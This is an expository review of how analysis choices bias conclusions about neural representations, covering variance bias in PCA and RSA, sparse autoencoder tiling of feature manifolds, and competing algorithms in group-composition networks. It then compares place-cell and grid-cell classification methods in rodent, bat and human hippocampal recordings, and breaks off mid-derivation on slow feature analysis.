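*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes the network in which an easy property explained over 50% of the variance and a hard one about 5%. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one of them, and the hard property was whether the sum of four others was odd. Knowing only three of those four gives no clue to the answer. The other 27 values were noise. The four-layer network learned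 to report both properties through separate outputs and made no mistakes on new inputs.

The researchers measured each property's share of the variance by predicting the activity of every unit in the last hidden layer from the property's value. Each property is true of half the inputs, so its share is proportional to the squared distance between the average activity pattern when it is true and the average pattern when it is false. If one property's share is ten times another's, its distance is therefore only about three times as large, and the output layer can compensate with weights about three times as large for the property with the smaller share.

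Interventions showed that the network used both patterns. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the difference between the two averages for the easy property flipped the network's answer about that property on every input, without changing its answers about the hard one. The same procedure worked for the hard property with a smaller change, but failed when the change was extremely large. Ranking directions by how small a change is needed to alter an answer would therefore put the hard property first, while ranking them by variance puts the easy one first.

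PCA had the opposite effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of the hidden layer, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy property, but it was no better than chance for the hard one until they kept at least four. Training on more easy properties pushed the hard one into even later components, where a two-dimensional plot would not show it.

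RSA still underestimated the similarity between networks computing hard properties when the researchers compared activity patterns by angle, which is less obviously driven by variance than distance is.

The order of learning accounted for only part of the gap. The network learned the easy property almost at once, but the variance that property explained kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard one. A gap remained even when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first.

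The rest of the gap arose because a network can compute a hard property in different ways. A simpler example is computing whether exactly one of X and Y is true. A network can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check for "X without Y" and for "Y without X". Both methods give the same answer, but their intermediate signals differ, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. To count every version at once, the researchers gave each combination of the four relevant inputs its own label and measured the variance that the labels explained together. With this measure, and with the hard property trained first, the gap disappeared, and the hard property sometimes came out slightly ahead. But this correction requires knowing which four inputs matter, which is what an interpretability researcher is usually trying to find out.

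Even among equally hard properties, those true of 10% of inputs explained less variance than those true of 50%. This is partly arithmetic, because with the same distance between the two average patterns, the rarer property has only 36% of the variance of the more common one. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, properties that came earlier in the output also explained more variance.

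Some networks reversed the pattern. On images of single objects, colour, the easiest property to learn, accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks. In residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, even though it was the hardest to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that harder properties always have less variance.

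In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues ask whether "bias" is the right word for the differences in variance, which reflect real differences in how the network computes the two properties and affect how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. They reply that the conclusions researchers draw from PCA, regression and RSA are biased, whatever one calls the representations. That seems right, because the variances are facts about the network and the mistake is to treat them as a measure of importance.

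They also give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A network that worked this way could compute a property perfectly even if no simple decoder could detect it. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows what is possible rather than what networks are likely to do.

### Why a sparse dictionary covers a circle with bumps

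Lampinen and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders inherit some of the bias toward high variance because they are trained to reduce squared error. They also have another bias, which is easiest to see on a circle. Suppose a network stores an angle θ, such as the position of an hour hand, as the point (cos θ, sin θ), and every angle is equally common.

PCA first calculates the covariances. The averages of cos² θ and sin² θ are both 1/2, and the average of cos θ · sin θ is 0, so the variance is 1/2 in every direction. PCA can therefore return any pair of perpendicular directions. The tuning curves of these two components are a cosine and a sine of θ, perhaps shifted by a constant angle, and together the components reconstruct every point exactly.

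Now suppose that a dictionary has *N* entries pointing in evenly spaced directions, that only one may be active at a time, and that activities cannot be negative. Each entry handles the points nearest to it, an arc that extends *a* = π/*N* on either side. For a point at an angle δ from the entry's direction, the best activity is cos δ, which leaves an error of length sin δ. The average squared error over the arc is

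(1/2*a*) ∫ sin² δ dδ = 1/2 − sin(2*a*)/(4*a*),

with the integral running from −*a* to *a*. The total variance is 1, so this is also the unexplained share. It is about 18% for 4 entries, 5% for 8 and 0.6% for 24. Every entry has a bump-shaped tuning curve, and the number and width of the bumps depend only on the size of the dictionary. The circle itself has no divisions.

Most sparse autoencoders penalise total activity instead of limiting it to one entry. Four entries, pointing both ways along two axes, can rebuild the circle exactly with at most two active at once. Their total activity is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or about 1.27. In a larger dictionary, each point lies between two closer neighbours, and the average is tan(*a*)/*a*, where *a* is half the angle between neighbours. This gives 1.05 for 8 entries and 1.006 for 24. The total cannot fall below 1, the distance from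 the centre to the circle. Extra entries therefore reduce the penalty even though four already leave no error.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 entries on such a circle. Each entry fired on its own arc, and together they covered the circle. The loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of entries. Some models of the hippocampus similarly use sparse coding to turn grid-like inputs into place cells.

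### How tiling can crowd out other features

Michaud and colleagues were concerned that a large dictionary might spend its entries on finer and finer tiles instead of finding rare features. In their model, each entry serves only one feature, and different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

Σ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is how often feature *i* is present, *n*ᵢ is the number of entries it gets, and *L*ᵢ is the loss that remains on it. A simple on-off feature needs one entry, and a second gives no benefit. With a manifold, each new entry reduces the loss a little more.

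Suppose the loss on a feature falls as *n*^−β when *n* dictionary entries are given to it, and the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as *i*^−(1+α). Total loss is lowest when each new entry goes to the feature where it reduces that loss most. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, the number grows only as the size raised to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, making the dictionary ten times as large multiplies the number of features found by only about five. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-off, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

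It is unclear whether real dictionaries have this problem. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often entries fire in dictionaries for Gemma 2, assuming one entry per feature. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. Those figures would put dictionaries well inside the wasteful range. But when they varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped. The loss levelled off at about two entries per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic because features in real networks vary in strength.

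They also looked directly for near-duplicates, since entries that tile one manifold finely should point in nearly the same direction. In some of the Gemma dictionaries, between 10 and 100 entries had a near-duplicate. They checked the near-duplicates in one dictionary of about 262,000 entries and found that all were dead, meaning that none fired even once across more than 250 million tokens (words or word fragments). This is evidence against very fine tiling in those dictionaries, though coarser tiling could still be common.

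### Assumptions built into the encoder

Varying the radius probably stopped the tiling because of the design of the encoder, the part of a sparse autoencoder that calculates the activities. In the standard design, called ReLU, each entry takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero, so it fires only on one side of a flat boundary. A straight line can cut any arc off a circle, which is how a ReLU entry gets a bump-shaped tuning curve. When the radius varies, however, the same line cuts off arcs of different widths, so no single threshold produces a narrow tile at every radius. For example, an entry that fires when the weighted sum exceeds 0.45 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at a radius of 0.5, but 77 degrees at a radius of 2.

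A ReLU dictionary entry fires on one side of a flat boundary, so along a straight line it can pick out only an end. Suppose a network uses one direction for two concepts, with a strength of 1 for the first, 2 for the second and 0 when neither is present. An entry can fire at 2 alone, but any entry that fires at 1 must also fire at 0 or 2. A ReLU dictionary therefore can't show a bump in the middle of a variable stored on a line, though it can show bumps for a variable stored on a curve.

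A ReLU entry can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Hindupur and colleagues describe this as an assumption of linear separability. The same assumption applies to JumpReLU, a variant that passes on only sums above a learned threshold.

Another common design, TopK, keeps the *k* largest sums for each input and sets the rest to zero. Ignoring constants, doubling the length of an activation doubles every sum and doesn't change which are largest, so each entry covers a set of wedges that spread out from the centre. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle at any radius. But it uses the same number of active entries for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. Earlier studies had found single directions for whether a statement is true and a two-dimensional circle for the days of the week, and a value of *k* that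 suits one may be wrong for the other. Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both non-linear boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and they report that it found concepts the other designs missed.

All three standard designs calculate every entry's activity in a single step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this favours dictionaries whose entries are nearly perpendicular, because two entries with similar directions respond to the same input and the encoder has no step for choosing between them. Their alternative, based on an older method called matching pursuit, picks the entry that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution and then picks the entry that best fits the remainder.

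In one experiment, single-step and matching-pursuit encoders were trained on images of handwritten digits. The ReLU dictionary learned entries that looked like whole digits, and the other single-step dictionaries learned pen strokes. In the matching-pursuit dictionary, the entries that were active most often were strokes, but the entries with the highest average activity were clean, whole digits. A researcher would therefore describe that dictionary differently depending on which ranking they used. There is no single correct way to divide handwriting into parts, so the experiment doesn't show which dictionary was right.

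Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, also identify an assumption in the training objective. A vision model divides an image into patches, and a standard sparse autoencoder scores each patch separately. Shuffling the patches leaves the score unchanged, so the objective doesn't reward a feature for grass for covering a whole lawn instead of scattered pieces of it. They added terms that encourage neighbouring patches to share features while leaving room for local detail. On artificial data with known dictionaries, this improved the recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 settings. They built the data from smooth regions and local details, as their method assumes, so the test measures the benefit of a correct assumption but not how well real images fit it.

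### Mixtures of known shapes

A real activation probably contains many features at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model it as a sum of points from a few manifolds:

*x* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ),

where the sum covers the manifolds that are active, *m*ᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, and *f*ᵢ places that position in activation space. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. If each manifold is a straight ray, it reduces to the usual picture in which every feature is a direction with a strength.

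In their terms, a dictionary captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of entries can rebuild all of it. On the circle, capture resembles the PCA solution. They prove that a low rebuilding error guarantees capture under certain conditions. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat subspace with *k* dimensions, the dictionary contains *k* entries that span exactly that subspace, and the cosine of the angle between any two entries in the whole dictionary has an absolute value less than 1/(2*k* − 1). If the rebuilding error is then at most λ everywhere on the manifold, those *k* entries alone can rebuild it with an error of at most a constant times λ.

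For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit on overlap is 1/3, so any two entries must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. A dictionary that tiles the circle with 24 entries has neighbours 15 degrees apart, so the theorem does not cover it. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder, similar to matching pursuit, whose activities can be negative, unlike those of a standard sparse autoencoder. Starting from the circle's centre, two entries with non-negative activities can rebuild only the wedge between them, and the full circle takes at least three.

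Bhalla and colleagues built an artificial test from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, doughnut-shaped surfaces, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the shapes to the same overall size because a dictionary would otherwise have concentrated on those with the largest variance. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained TopK dictionaries with 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

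They describe three outcomes:

- In capture, the same small group of entries is active all over the manifold.
- In shattering, the entries divide the manifold between them and are rarely active together, as on the finely tiled circle.
- In dilution, several overlapping entries are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Capture was best with about four active entries. It got worse with fewer, which the researchers associate with shattering, and with more, which they associate with dilution. Only one of their nine settings, with three active entries, had fewer than the best one, so the evidence for a decline at the low end is weak. Reconstruction error can be low whether a manifold is captured, shattered or diluted, so it can't be used to tell which has occurred.

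To find out which entries belong to the same manifold, they used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They recorded each entry as on (*s*ᵢ = 1) or off (*s*ᵢ = −1) and fitted the probability of each overall pattern as

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ *s*ᵢ),

where the first sum covers every pair of entries. The term *h*ᵢ accounts for how often an entry is on. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ describes whether two entries tend to be on together once the model has taken all the others into account. Capture gives positive couplings within a group, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The researchers grouped entries with strong couplings of either sign. On the artificial data, the groups corresponded to the true manifolds, and rebuilding the activations from each group reproduced its shape. The groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active entries.

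Including negative couplings matters because two features that cover different stretches of one curve are seldom active at the same time. A researcher who grouped features only by positive correlation would treat them as unrelated.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five grouping measures on dictionary entries for colours, days of the week and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. The Ising couplings, and a measure of how often one entry is on when another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Ordinary correlation between activities and similarity between the entries' directions separated them less clearly. The comparison used only nine entries, which the researchers had selected using labelled data.

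The dictionaries for Llama mostly showed dilution. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the researchers added entries, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Individual entries still had localised tuning curves, much like the features that tile a curve of character counts in another language model. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some entries that peaked every ten years (a multi-peaked code) and others that carried information about the decade.

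Different dictionaries had quite different entries but agreed well on how inputs were arranged along a given manifold. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may therefore be one way of dividing a manifold that all of them represent. The researchers also trained SpaDE, which is intended to find shapes that the others miss, on Llama, where it explained about 62% of the variance. They kept other dictionaries for their main analysis only if they explained more than 85%, so SpaDE would not have qualified by that standard.

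### One task and several algorithms

Knowing the task does not always tell us which algorithm a network uses. One example is a network that composes permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible permutations, *a* and *b*, the network has to identify the single permutation *ab* that has the same effect as both in succession. It does this by scoring each of the 120 candidates, *c*.

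Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes permutations and other symmetries with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to composing the permutations. The character of a permutation is the sum of the numbers on its matrix's diagonal, and it is largest for the permutation that leaves everything in place. On their account, the network works in three steps:

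1. It converts *a* and *b* into matrices.
2. It multiplies the matrices to get the matrix for *ab*.
3. It scores each candidate *c* by the character of *abc*⁻¹, where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*. The character is largest when *c* equals *ab*.

They first compared the network's scores with the characters of each possible representation. The correlation was 0.767 for the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, and 0.509 for the "sign" representation, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. It was zero for all the others. The two characters are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of their correlations can be added to get the share of the variance in the scores that they explain together, which was 84.8%. Discarding the rest did not make the network perform worse, and by one measure it reduced the loss by 70%.

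Chughtai and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that the tables that convert permutations into activations used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which matches the 16 numbers in a standard matrix plus one for the sign. They also found the matrix for *ab* in the hidden layer. Ablating the parts that should matter under their account ruined the network's performance.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with one hidden layer on the same task, and on the permutations of six objects. It concluded instead that the networks use circuits based on subgroups and cosets, and tested this with interventions. For five objects, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. This subgroup has five cosets of 24 permutations, one for each position where object 1 can end up, so knowing which coset a permutation belongs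 to is the same as knowing where it sends object 1.

The correlations could not distinguish between the two accounts, because a network that used only cosets could also produce them. For each of the five objects, such a network could check whether *ab* and *c* send the object to the same position, and give *c* a point for each match. The total equals the number of objects that *abc*⁻¹ leaves in place, which is always one more than the standard character of *abc*⁻¹. The network's scores would therefore correlate perfectly with the standard character, even though it never multiplies matrices. The sign character has a coset version too, since the even permutations form a subgroup and the odd ones are its only other coset.

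Counting dimensions doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. The 25 yes-or-no facts of the form "*a* sends object *i* to position *j*" span 17 dimensions as functions of *a*, made up of a constant and the same 16 that the standard matrices use. Ablating those 16 would damage both algorithms, so the interventions by Chughtai and colleagues removed parts that the two accounts share. Single neurons are more informative. If a neuron's input depends only on which coset a permutation belongs to, it has the same value for all 24 permutations in a coset, and its correlation ratio is 1 when the researcher groups permutations by coset. An arbitrary mixture of matrix entries would vary within the groups, so its ratio would be below 1.

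Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, sought one account of both sets of findings. Their account uses sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation, one such set is the five corners of a regular simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. Each permutation rearranges the corners, and the permutations that send corner 1 to corner 3 form a coset. The matrix description and the coset description can therefore both be true of the same network.

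Wu and colleagues tested their explanation of the network with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a lower bound on its accuracy without checking every input. With only 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects, researchers can measure the accuracy directly, so the bound is useful as a test of the explanation. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case, which weakens the bound. This is a stricter standard than a high correlation or a successful ablation, because the researcher has to account for everything that could change the answer. A different explanation of the same network could still lead to an equally good bound.

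## Recordings of place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists who record from the hippocampus measure hundreds of cells at a time and, like interpretability researchers, need a rule for choosing which to study. John O'Keefe's original 1976 definition of a place cell required only that the animal be in a certain position for the cell to fire at its highest rate. Researchers have since turned this idea into several numerical tests, which often pick different cells.

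### Four tests applied to the same cells

*Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* (Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) compared four published tests for place cells in mice running through a 200 cm virtual corridor. The study used calcium imaging, which makes cells glow more brightly when they are active. Averaging a cell's brightness at each location gives its tuning curve for position.

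- The Peak method uses the highest point of the tuning curve. It shifts the cell's activity in time relative to the mouse's position, recalculates the peak, and repeats this 500 times. A cell passes if its real peak is in the top 1% of the shifted ones.
- The Stability method correlates the tuning curve from the first half of the session with the one from the second half. A cell passes if this correlation is above the 95th percentile of those between its own first half and the second halves of other cells.
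- The Combination method looks for a stretch of track, between 20 and 120 cm long, where activity exceeds a quarter of the difference between peak and baseline. Average activity inside the stretch must be at least four times that outside it, and the cell must be active on at least 20% of runs. A cell fails if 5% or more of its shuffled versions also meet these rules.
- The Information method calculates Σ *f*ᵢ log₂(*f*ᵢ/*f*), where *f*ᵢ is the cell's average activity at location *i* and *f* is its overall average. A cell passes if the result is in the top 5% of its time-shifted versions.

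Grijseels and colleagues first tried the methods on simulated cells. In the standard simulation, 20 cells had a single bell-shaped place field 50 cm wide, and 80 contained only noise. Other simulations varied features such as the width and number of the fields. The researchers then applied the methods to recordings from four mice. The table gives the results for the standard simulation and for the mice.

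| Method | Simulated place cells found | Simulated noise cells rejected | Real cells selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Nearly all | 99% | 34.5% |
| Stability | Nearly all | 76% after 100 runs | 16.5% |
| Combination | 79% after 20 or more runs | 100% | 3.9% |
| Information | Nearly all | 95% | 47.0% |

The 99% and 95% in the table follow from the methods' cutoffs, which let through 1% and 5% of unrelated cells. Because noise cells outnumber place cells by four to one, the Stability method's 76% means that it selects about 19 noise cells along with the 20 place cells. Its accuracy fell as the mouse made more runs, probably because the noise averaged out, making the two halves of a noise cell's session look more alike.

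The Combination method missed fields narrower than 40 cm or wider than 160 cm. It also found far fewer of the cells with more than two fields, while the other methods still found cells with four. The drop is probably due to its requirement that activity inside a field be at least four times the activity outside. Extra fields leave less of the track where the cell is quiet, and their edges raise the activity there. For the simulated fields, before adding noise, the ratio of activity inside the fields to activity between them is about 36 with one field, 13 with two, 6 with three and 2 with four. If a cell's other fields count as "outside", the ratio is only about 3 with two fields.

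Grijseels and colleagues point out that a cell whose activity climbs steadily along the track carries a good deal of information about position but has no clear place field, so these methods would not count it as a place cell. They didn't simulate such a cell, though, and a reliable ramp might well pass the Stability or Information test. The Combination method would certainly reject a straight ramp that starts from zero, because the ramp is above a quarter of its maximum for the last 150 cm of the track and the method allows at most 120 cm. The method misses this monotonic code because it assumes a bump, while a correlation score would detect the ramp but miss cells with bumps.

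All the simulated place cells had bumps, so the simulations show how well each method finds bumps and little else. The researchers' recommendation of the Peak method for most purposes has the same limit.

### How much the selections overlap

Only 1.1% of the real cells passed all four tests. At most 3.9% could have, because that was the share that passed the Combination test. The Peak and Information tests agreed fairly well, with 28.7% of all cells passing both.

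Grijseels and colleagues conclude that the other pairs of methods select largely independent populations, because their overlaps were not significantly greater than chance. A nonsignificant result from only eight recording sessions is weak evidence of independence. If the Peak and Combination methods selected cells independently, about 1.3% of cells would pass both. In fact 2.8% did, which is roughly 70% of the cells that the Combination method selected. Its selection therefore looks more like a small subset of the Peak method's selection than a separate population.

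The Peak and Stability methods differ more. About two-thirds of the cells that passed the Peak test failed the Stability test, often because a field had appeared, disappeared or moved partway through the session. Whether such a cell counts as a place cell depends on the definition, so neither method is simply wrong.

Even the choice of control affects how many cells pass. The Combination method cuts a cell's activity into chunks and shuffles them. When the researchers used the Peak method's time shifts instead and kept all the other rules, the share of cells that passed rose from 3.9% to 14.8%. They had also left out one of the Combination method's usual cleaning steps, which would have rejected every cell in their data, so 3.9% may understate the share that would pass in recordings suited to the method.

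These differences can produce false results in experiments. Suppose mice with a certain mutation run less than other mice. The Combination method finds fewer place cells when there are fewer runs, so the mutation would seem to reduce the number of place cells even if it had no effect on them.

### Sharp tuning and consistent tuning

Researchers tend to use different tests for place cells in rats and in people, which makes the two species hard to compare. Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, applied both sets of tests to both species. The rat data came from four animals running along a 250 cm track, with more than 3,000 neurons in each running direction. The human data came from 306 neurons in 19 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients were moved along a virtual track on a screen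 while they learned where objects were.

Rat studies usually rely on spatial information, measured in bits per spike (a spike is one firing of a neuron):

SI = Σ *p*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ/*f*) log₂(*f*ᵢ/*f*),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of time that the animal spends at location *i*. Many studies require at least 0.25 or 0.5 bits per spike. If a cell fires only within a fraction *p* of the track, at a constant rate, its score is log₂(1/*p*), so smaller fields score higher.

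Dividing by the number of spikes reverses the ranking that mutual information gave to the four imaginary units above. Unit B, active at one value in nine, scores 3.17 bits per spike, while the ramp R scores 0.38. On a track with many locations, a firing rate that rises linearly from zero scores 0.28. If the lowest rate is instead a tenth of the highest, the score is 0.17, which is below even the lenient cutoff, however reliably the unit indicates position.

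Human studies usually use analysis of variance (ANOVA). Its *F* statistic compares the variation in firing between locations with the variation between repeated visits to the same location. With *k* locations and *n* readings, it is a rescaled version of the correlation ratio, η²:

*F* = [η²/(*k* − 1)] / [(1 − η²)/(*n* − *k*)]

Because *F* takes the number of readings into account, even a weak relation can pass. In the human data, neurons began to pass at an *F* of about 1.6. If each of the 64 trials supplies one reading at each of 40 locations, position explains about 2.4% of the variance in a neuron's firing at that threshold, compared with 1.5% expected by chance.

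Zhang and colleagues tested each neuron's spatial information in two ways, against a fixed cutoff of 0.25 and against 1,000 shuffled versions of the neuron. They always tested *F* against shuffled versions.

| Neurons and test for spatial information | Passed both | ANOVA only | Spatial information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, shuffled versions | 69.4% | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| Rats, fixed cutoff | 57.5% | 26.0% | 9.4% |
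| Humans, shuffled versions | 12.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Humans, fixed cutoff | 1.0% | 13.1% | 9.1% |

The two scores mostly agreed when using shuffled versions, but selected almost entirely different human neurons when using the fixed cutoff. Only about one in ten of the human neurons that exceeded the cutoff also passed the ANOVA test. A neuron that fires rarely can get a high spatial information score from a few spikes that happen to fall close together, and comparing it with its own shuffled versions accounts for this.

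In simulations, raising a cell's background firing steadily lowered its spatial information but had little effect on *F* after an initial drop. Moving the place field slightly from trial to trial, or removing it from some trials, sharply reduced *F* but left spatial information almost unchanged. Spatial information barely detects this instability, so many rat studies add a separate stability test. The scores also favored different field widths. On a track with 50 locations, spatial information was highest for fields with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 locations, while *F* was highest for fields with a standard deviation of 6 to 8.

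Human neurons tend to have broader fields and more background firing, so a cutoff developed for rats makes the human hippocampus seem to contain fewer place cells. The test doesn't explain the whole difference, since *F* reached 400 in the rats and only 3.12 in the patients. The rats were also walking through a real space for a reward, while the patients were passively watching a screen in hospital, so we can't tell from these data how much of the gap is due to species.

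### Entorhinal cells that fit no expected shape

The entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus, contains grid cells. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The same region contains border cells, which fire near walls, as well as head direction cells and cells whose firing rises with running speed. Researchers usually identify each type by scoring how well a cell's firing matches the pattern expected of that type.

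In *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) compared these scores with a test that assumes no particular shape. They recorded 794 cells in 14 mice searching for scattered food. A cell counted as a grid, border, head direction or speed cell if it scored above the 99th percentile of its shuffled recordings. By this standard, 332 cells (42%) belonged to at least one type.

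Their alternative was a statistical model that predicts a cell's spikes. It divides the floor into 400 squares, head direction into 18 ranges and running speed into 10, and gives each square or range an adjustable number. To predict the firing rate, it adds the numbers for the animal's current position, direction and speed, and takes the exponential of the sum. Because each square or range has a separate number, the tuning curves can have any shape. The researchers kept a variable only if it significantly improved predictions for parts of the recording that they had not used to fit the model.

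Under the model, 561 cells (71%) encoded position, head direction or speed. Adding the phase of the theta rhythm, a regular brain oscillation, raised the total to 617 (77%). Of these, 334 had failed every shape test.

The extra cells had the kinds of codes that the shape scores would be expected to miss:

- The extra position cells averaged 1.9 irregular firing fields each, compared with 5.7 for grid cells.
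- The extra direction cells tended to have more peaks. The usual score treats the firing in each direction as an arrow and averages the arrows, so two equal peaks in opposite directions cancel out.
- The extra speed cells included some that fired less as the mouse sped up and others whose firing rose and then fell. The usual speed score is a correlation coefficient, with a cutoff that only positive values can pass.

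The model also classified 37% of all cells as encoding more than one of the three variables, whereas only 7% passed more than one shape test. Position and head direction were about twice as easy to decode from these mixed cells as from cells that encoded one variable. This is partly because the researchers grouped the cells by how many variables they encoded, and a cell that encodes two variables helps decode both.

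The model takes the exponential of a sum, which assumes that position, direction and speed each multiply the firing rate by a separate factor. It would therefore poorly fit a cell that preferred north in one corner and south in another. The researchers also chose which variables to include. The model missed 49 cells that had passed a shape test, most likely because their tuning was less stable.

A new score can also define a new cell type. Kinkhabwala, Gu and colleagues (2020, *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation*) recorded 789 entorhinal units while mice ran along virtual tracks lined with pairs of towers. They made a template equal to 1 at the towers and 0 elsewhere, and correlated it with each unit's firing, allowing for a small shift along the track. About 13% of units scored above the 95th percentile of shuffled data, and the researchers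 named them cue cells. Nearly two-thirds of the cue cells did not qualify as grid or border cells.

Since that cutoff lets through 5% of unrelated units, chance could account for up to about a third of the cue cells. But when the researchers removed the last three pairs of towers from the track, the firing fields near those towers disappeared, which is much better evidence than the score alone that the group responds to landmarks. In a plain box without towers, most of the same cells had irregular but stable firing patterns that none of the older scores would have picked out.

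### Small enclosures and long tunnels

For decades, researchers studied place cells mainly in boxes and on tracks one or two metres across. Most place cells have a single field in spaces that small, so the size of the space limited what researchers could find. *Grid codes vs. multi-scale, multi-field place codes for space* (2024) describes how these recordings led to the widely accepted idea that place cells divide an environment into a limited number of separate fields, and how that idea shaped later experiments and models.

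Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, found cells with several fields when rats explored a 1.8 by 1.4 m box instead of the standard 76 cm wide cylinder. The effect is much larger over longer distances. Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2021), in *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*, recorded from five bats flying back and forth through a 200 m tunnel. Their place cells averaged 4.9 fields in each direction, and some had more than ten. The fields were between 0.6 and 32 m long, and in one cell the longest was about 20 times as long as the shortest. Only about 12% of the cells had just one field.

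The researchers then closed off a 6 m segment of the tunnel and recorded from three other bats. Cells there had only one or two fields, and nearly half were inactive during flight.

Much of this difference could come from seeing only a small part of a larger pattern. In the long tunnel, the gaps between fields were distributed as expected if the fields were scattered at random. At 4.9 fields per 200 m, a 6 m stretch would contain an average of 0.15 field centres per cell. About 86% of cells would have no field centred there, and 93% of the rest would have exactly one. A researcher who recorded only from that stretch would conclude that place cells have single fields and that many cells have none.

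Place fields also change with the size of the space. Harland, Contreras and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal CA1 hippocampal place cells form a multi-scale representation of megaspace*, recorded the same cells in a small enclosure of 2.2 m² and a large one of 18.6 m². They trained rats to follow a small robot carrying food so that the animals would cover the whole floor. In the small enclosure, 91% of cells had one or two fields, while in the large enclosure 82% had between two and five. The fields were also bigger in the large enclosure, but the average cell covered only about 2% more of the total floor area.

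How much the total field area varied between cells depended heavily on how the researchers drew the edges of the fields. When they set a separate threshold for each cell, based on its average firing, nearly all the cells covered about the same total area, however many fields they had. With a single threshold of one spike per second for every cell, the total areas varied widely, and 45 of the 383 cells had no fields. Most cells had several fields of different sizes with either threshold.

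Multiple fields can also appear because an environment repeats itself, as *Leveraging place field repetition to understand positional versus nonpositional inputs to hippocampal* notes. But landmarks don't seem to explain the bat results, since the fields were no more common near them than elsewhere. Another study of bats in the 200 m tunnel, *Fragmented replay of very large environments in the hippocampus of bats*, examined replay, in which the hippocampus, during rest or sleep, rapidly repeats its activity from an earlier journey. Individual neurons fired several times in each replay, in keeping with their multiple fields, so the extra fields are unlikely to be just responses to things the bats saw along the way.

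In simulations by Eliav and colleagues, about 50 neurons, each with multiple fields of varying sizes, were enough to locate an animal to within 2 m in a space 1,000 m long, while populations with one field per neuron needed far more neurons. A test that requires a single clear field would reject the cells that best represent a large space.

### How the objective shapes the cell type

Computer models of the hippocampus show that the shape of a tuning curve can depend on the objective used to produce it. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) simulates an animal moving around while a network processes what it sees. The network uses slow feature analysis, which extracts signals that vary as slowly as possible without being constant. The resulting units respond in grid-like patterns across the whole space. A sparse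 coding step then combines these units into place cells, head direction cells, or cells that respond to the spot the animal is looking at.

The case of an animal running at a steady speed along a track of length *L* shows why this happens. The slowest signals are those with the smallest average squared slope, once they all have the same variance and are uncorrelated with one another. These are the waves

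cos(π*x*/*L*), cos(2π*x*/*L*), cos(3π*x*/*L*), ...

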